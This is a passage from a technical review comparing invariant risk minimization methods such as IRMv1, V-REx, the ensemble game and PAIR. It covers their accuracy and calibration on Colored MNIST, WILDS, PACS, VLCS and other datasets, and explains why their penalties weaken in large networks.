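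The game's standard deviations are smaller on all four datasets. On dSprites this isn't an advantage, because V-IRM consistently scores 50%. On the other datasets, the stopping rule may have reduced the variation, since it ended the game's runs at the dip in training accuracy.

More importantly, IRM's large variance didn't recur in later work. Chen and colleagues ran IRMv1 ten times on Colored MNIST and got 67.3% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, against 9.6 in the earlier paper. When Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over their 19 test environments, the standard deviation between full-batch runs was 0.33 points for IRMv1 and 0.42 for the game. The game's reported advantage in variance seems to reflect one implementation of IRM.

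### The game on more realistic images

Zhang and colleagues also tested the game with a larger network, ResNet-18, on five other datasets. They added the spurious feature to two of these, using background colour in Colored Object and an MNIST digit attached to each picture in CIFAR-MNIST. For CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, and they varied how strongly smiling correlated with hair colour. VLCS and PACS contain ordinary differences between image collections. The last column gives the gap between ERM's best and worst environments, a rough guide to how much ERM relied on unstable features.

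| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Ensemble game | BLOC-IRM | ERM's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Object | 41.1% | 64.4% | 62.9% | 66.0% | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4% | 61.5% | 60.4% | 63.7% | 85.5 |
| CelebA | 72.4% | 72.5% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 10.7 |
| VLCS | 63.2% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 63.6% | 12.4 |
| PACS | 70.0% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 70.3% | 14.3 |

The game gained 20 points or more over ERM on the first two datasets and nothing on the rest. It had the lowest average of the nine methods tested on CelebA, VLCS and PACS. Its difference from ERM on CelebA is within the noise, but on PACS it trailed ERM by 1.8 points, which is more than ten standard errors over ten runs.

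The CelebA row is the most informative. The researchers controlled the strength of a real hair-colour correlation, the kind IRM is meant to remove, yet ERM's accuracy varied by only about 11 points between environments. ERM already relied mostly on the mouth, so an invariance method had little to correct.

### PAIR on Colored MNIST

Chen and colleagues compared PAIR-o with the objectives it combines on Colored MNIST and on a modified version with 10% label noise, where IRMv1 is known to fail. IRMX combines ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx. The table gives percentage accuracy over ten runs. The range for PAIR-o covers three variants that differ in which gradients set the weights.

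| Method | Colored MNIST | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| IRMX, weighted sum | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| PAIR-o | 68.6 to 69.2 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| Best possible | 75 | 90 |

V-REx alone achieves most of PAIR-o's gain over IRMv1. On the modified version, it accounts for 6.1 of the 6.9 points. On the original, it accounts for 1.3 of the 1.9 points gained by the best PAIR-o variant, and for the whole gain of the other two. The remaining gains, 0.8 points on the modified version and 0.6 on the original, are each less than two standard errors.

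The weighted sum did worse than V-REx alone on both versions, so adding the IRMv1 penalty with fixed weights lowered accuracy. PAIR-o's main benefit here was avoiding that drop. A developer could also have avoided it by leaving IRMv1 out, at least on this problem, where V-REx is sufficient in theory.

### PAIR on six WILDS datasets

WILDS contains distribution shifts that arise in practice, so it is the harder test. Chen and colleagues ran PAIR-o on six of its datasets:

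- **Camelyon17:** finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital.
- **CivilComments:** detecting toxic comments, scored on the worst demographic group.
- **FMoW:** identifying land use from satellite images, scored on the worst region.
- **iWildCam:** identifying animals at new camera locations.
- **PovertyMap:** estimating wealth from satellite images, scored by correlation in the worst group.
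- **RxRx1:** recognising genetic treatments from images of cells in new experimental batches.

LISA, the strongest rival, is a data-augmentation method. Higher scores are better except in the last row.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | IRMX, weighted sum | PAIR-o | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 71.5 ± 8.3 | 67.0 ± 6.6 | 74.0 ± 7.0 | 74.7 ± 6.1 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | 64.9 ± 1.2 | 74.3 ± 0.8 | 75.2 ± 0.7 | 70.8 ± 1.0 |
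| FMoW | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 27.2 ± 0.8 | 33.7 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 1.1 | 33.5 ± 0.7 |
| iWildCam | 30.8 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 27.6 ± 0.7 | 26.6 ± 0.9 | 27.9 ± 0.7 | 24.0 ± 0.5 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.48 ± 0.07 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.8 | 7.5 ± 0.8 | 28.7 ± 0.2 | 28.8 ± 0.1 | 31.9 ± 0.8 |
| Average rank | 4.50 | 7.67 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 2.17 | 2.67 |

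PAIR-o has the best average rank of the nine methods, 2.17 compared with 4.50 for ERM. (LISA's published average rank of 2.67 seems to be an error, since its scores give 3.00. Correcting it slightly widens PAIR-o's lead.) But ranks don't reflect the size of the differences, and PAIR-o and ERM are closer than their ranks suggest. PAIR-o is clearly ahead on CivilComments and FMoW, while ERM is clearly ahead on iWildCam and RxRx1. On Camelyon17 and PovertyMap, PAIR-o's lead is much smaller than the error bars.

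The largest gain is 19 points on CivilComments, and much of it probably comes from extra information. The environments there involve the demographic groups that comments mention, and the score is also based on those groups. Group robust optimisation, which uses the same information, reached 70.0%.

On RxRx1, IRMv1 and V-REx each cut the score to about 8, yet the weighted sum of the two penalties scored 28.7. A gentler training schedule or smaller weights for the weighted sum is a more likely explanation than two harmful penalties cancelling out. If so, the table exaggerates the benefit of combining the penalties.

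For the same reason, the weighted sum is the best baseline for judging PAIR's optimiser. PAIR-o beat it on all six datasets, which would be unlikely by chance if the two were equally good, so the optimiser seems to help fairly reliably. Most of the margins are small: 1.8 points on FMoW, 1.3 on iWildCam, 0.9 on CivilComments and 0.1 on RxRx1.

### The game and PAIR side by side

Of these studies, only *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* tested the game and PAIR together. It studies calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and was not designed to find out which of the two methods is more accurate. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level.

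The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of them, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

An invariant predictor's outputs should mean the same thing in every environment, so its ECE should be about equal in all of them. The study uses the variance of ECE between environments as a measure of invariance. High variance is evidence against invariance, but low variance does not establish it, because a model could be overconfident by 10 points on one kind of prediction in one environment and on another kind in the next without its ECE changing.

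The table shows results on Rotated MNIST, PACS and VLCS with three seeds per method. IB-IRM adds an information-bottleneck penalty to IRMv1.

| Measure | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-IRM | Ensemble game | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Rotated MNIST | 88.3% | 89.7% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| Accuracy, PACS | 73.8% | 76.9% | 75.5% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy, VLCS | 70.0% | 67.7% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
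| ECE variance, Rotated MNIST | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 11.2 |
| ECE variance, PACS | 19.9 | 23.6 | 22.1 | 16.7 | 6.2 |
| ECE variance, VLCS | 18.0 | 66.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 33.5 |

The accuracies can't show which method is best, because the researchers stopped each run when it reached a set validation accuracy and chose that threshold to make the methods' test accuracies as similar as possible. Even so, the game averaged 76.7% and PAIR 75.5%, compared with 77.4% for ERM, so there is no sign that either has an advantage over ERM.

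The study identifies IB-IRM as the method with the most consistent calibration. The game has about the same average ECE variance (9.2, against 9.4 for IB-IRM), though IB-IRM does better on a related measure that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. PAIR's calibration varies the least of any method on PACS but is among the most variable on VLCS, where its variance of 33.5 has a spread of about 20. With only three seeds, this difference between datasets is weak evidence.

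On Colored MNIST, by contrast, PAIR and IRMv1 were about equally well calibrated in training and test environments, while ERM and the game were often overconfident at test time. The researchers suggest that the game's separate classifiers overfit their own environments. That would fit the oscillation described earlier, but it doesn't explain why the game did comparatively well on VLCS.

### Why penalties weaken in large networks

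Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, offer a reason for the poor results outside synthetic data. Suppose the training losses sum to at most $\delta$, and let $L$ be the most that the gradient with respect to the scale factor $w$ can change per unit of $w$. Then in every training environment

$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|^2 \le 2L\delta.$$

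If the gradient is $g$, a step of length $|g|/L$ against it lowers the loss by at least $g^2/(2L)$. The loss can't go below zero, so $g^2/(2L)$ can't exceed the current loss.

A model that fits its training data almost perfectly has almost no IRMv1 penalty, whatever features it uses, and a large network can fit that well by memorising the data. Similar training environments add to the problem, because a spurious feature can then lower the loss in all of them.

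The same argument applies to methods other than IRMv1. Losses that are never negative and sum to at most $\delta$ have a variance of at most $\delta^2/4$, so the V-REx penalty is close to zero, as are all three of PAIR's objectives. In the ensemble game, no environment could lower its loss by more than $\delta$, so the memorising ensemble is nearly an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect on Colored MNIST, where nearly every invariance method lost accuracy when they made the network's layers wider than the usual 390 units.

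Yoshida and Slavakis propose a penalty that squares the gradient for each example before averaging, whereas IRMv1 averages first. This penalty is linear in the data distribution, so they can extrapolate it as REx extrapolates losses. One version, mm-IRMv1, takes the worst case over mixtures with some negative weights. The other, v-IRMv1, adds the variance between environments.

Squaring first has a drawback, which shows up in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The shape-only predictor has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, but its new penalty is 0.19 in both environments because individual labels are noisy. The ERM solution's new penalties are 0.10 and 0.18, so without extrapolation the predictor that uses colour has the lower penalty. Protection against relying on colour therefore comes from the REx-style extrapolation, which penalises the difference between 0.10 and 0.18. For mm-IRMv1, a minimum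 weight of about −0.1 is enough to give the shape-only predictor the lower penalty.

In a simulation with five causes and five effects of the label, the environments differ in a noise scale. The causal error is the average squared difference between the learned weights on the causes and their true value of 1.

| Noise scales in training | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 ± 0.84 | 0.41 ± 0.65 | 0.22 ± 0.37 |
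| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 ± 0.09 | 1.15 ± 0.02 | 1.01 ± 0.31 |

The new penalties help most in the middle row. But a model that ignores the causes, giving each a weight of zero, would have an error of exactly 1. When the environments are most alike, even the best method does no better than that on this measure.

On images, with ResNet-18, v-IRMv1 averaged 69.3% over four datasets, IRMv1 68.2% and ERM 48.4%. The whole advantage over ERM comes from Colored MNIST and Colored Fashion MNIST. On PACS, ERM had the highest mean, 76.7%, and averaged over PACS and VLCS, ERM and v-IRMv1 are within 0.1 points. BLOC-IRM trailed ERM by more than 5 points on both PACS and VLCS, although it had narrowly beaten ERM on both in its developers' tests. Those earlier tests included accuracy on the training domains in their averages, which may partly explain the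 difference. Yoshida and Slavakis cite the ensemble game and PAIR but did not test either.

### Other data and larger models

ERM, IRM and V-REx also score about the same on graph data. GOOD's *Leaderboard* includes a test of how well each method predicts whether molecules inhibit HIV, with ten runs per method. In one split, the relation between molecule and label changes along with the molecule's core structure, which is closer to the situation IRM was made for. ERM scored 72.5 there, V-REx 72.2 and IRM 71.8, with standard deviations of about 1.3. When only the mix of core structures changed, ERM scored 69.6, V-REx 69.3 and IRM 70.2, with even larger standard deviations.

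On newer image models, the choice of network has mattered far more than the choice of objective. *ERM++* improved on ordinary ERM by 15% with ViT-B, a transformer that the original DomainBed study did not include. The top entries in HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, a list of published scores on wildlife photographs, range from 60.7% to 69.6%. All of them use large or heavily pretrained networks, and none uses the ensemble game or PAIR. In DomainBed's first version, ERM with ResNet-50 scored 47.2% and IRM scored 47.9%.
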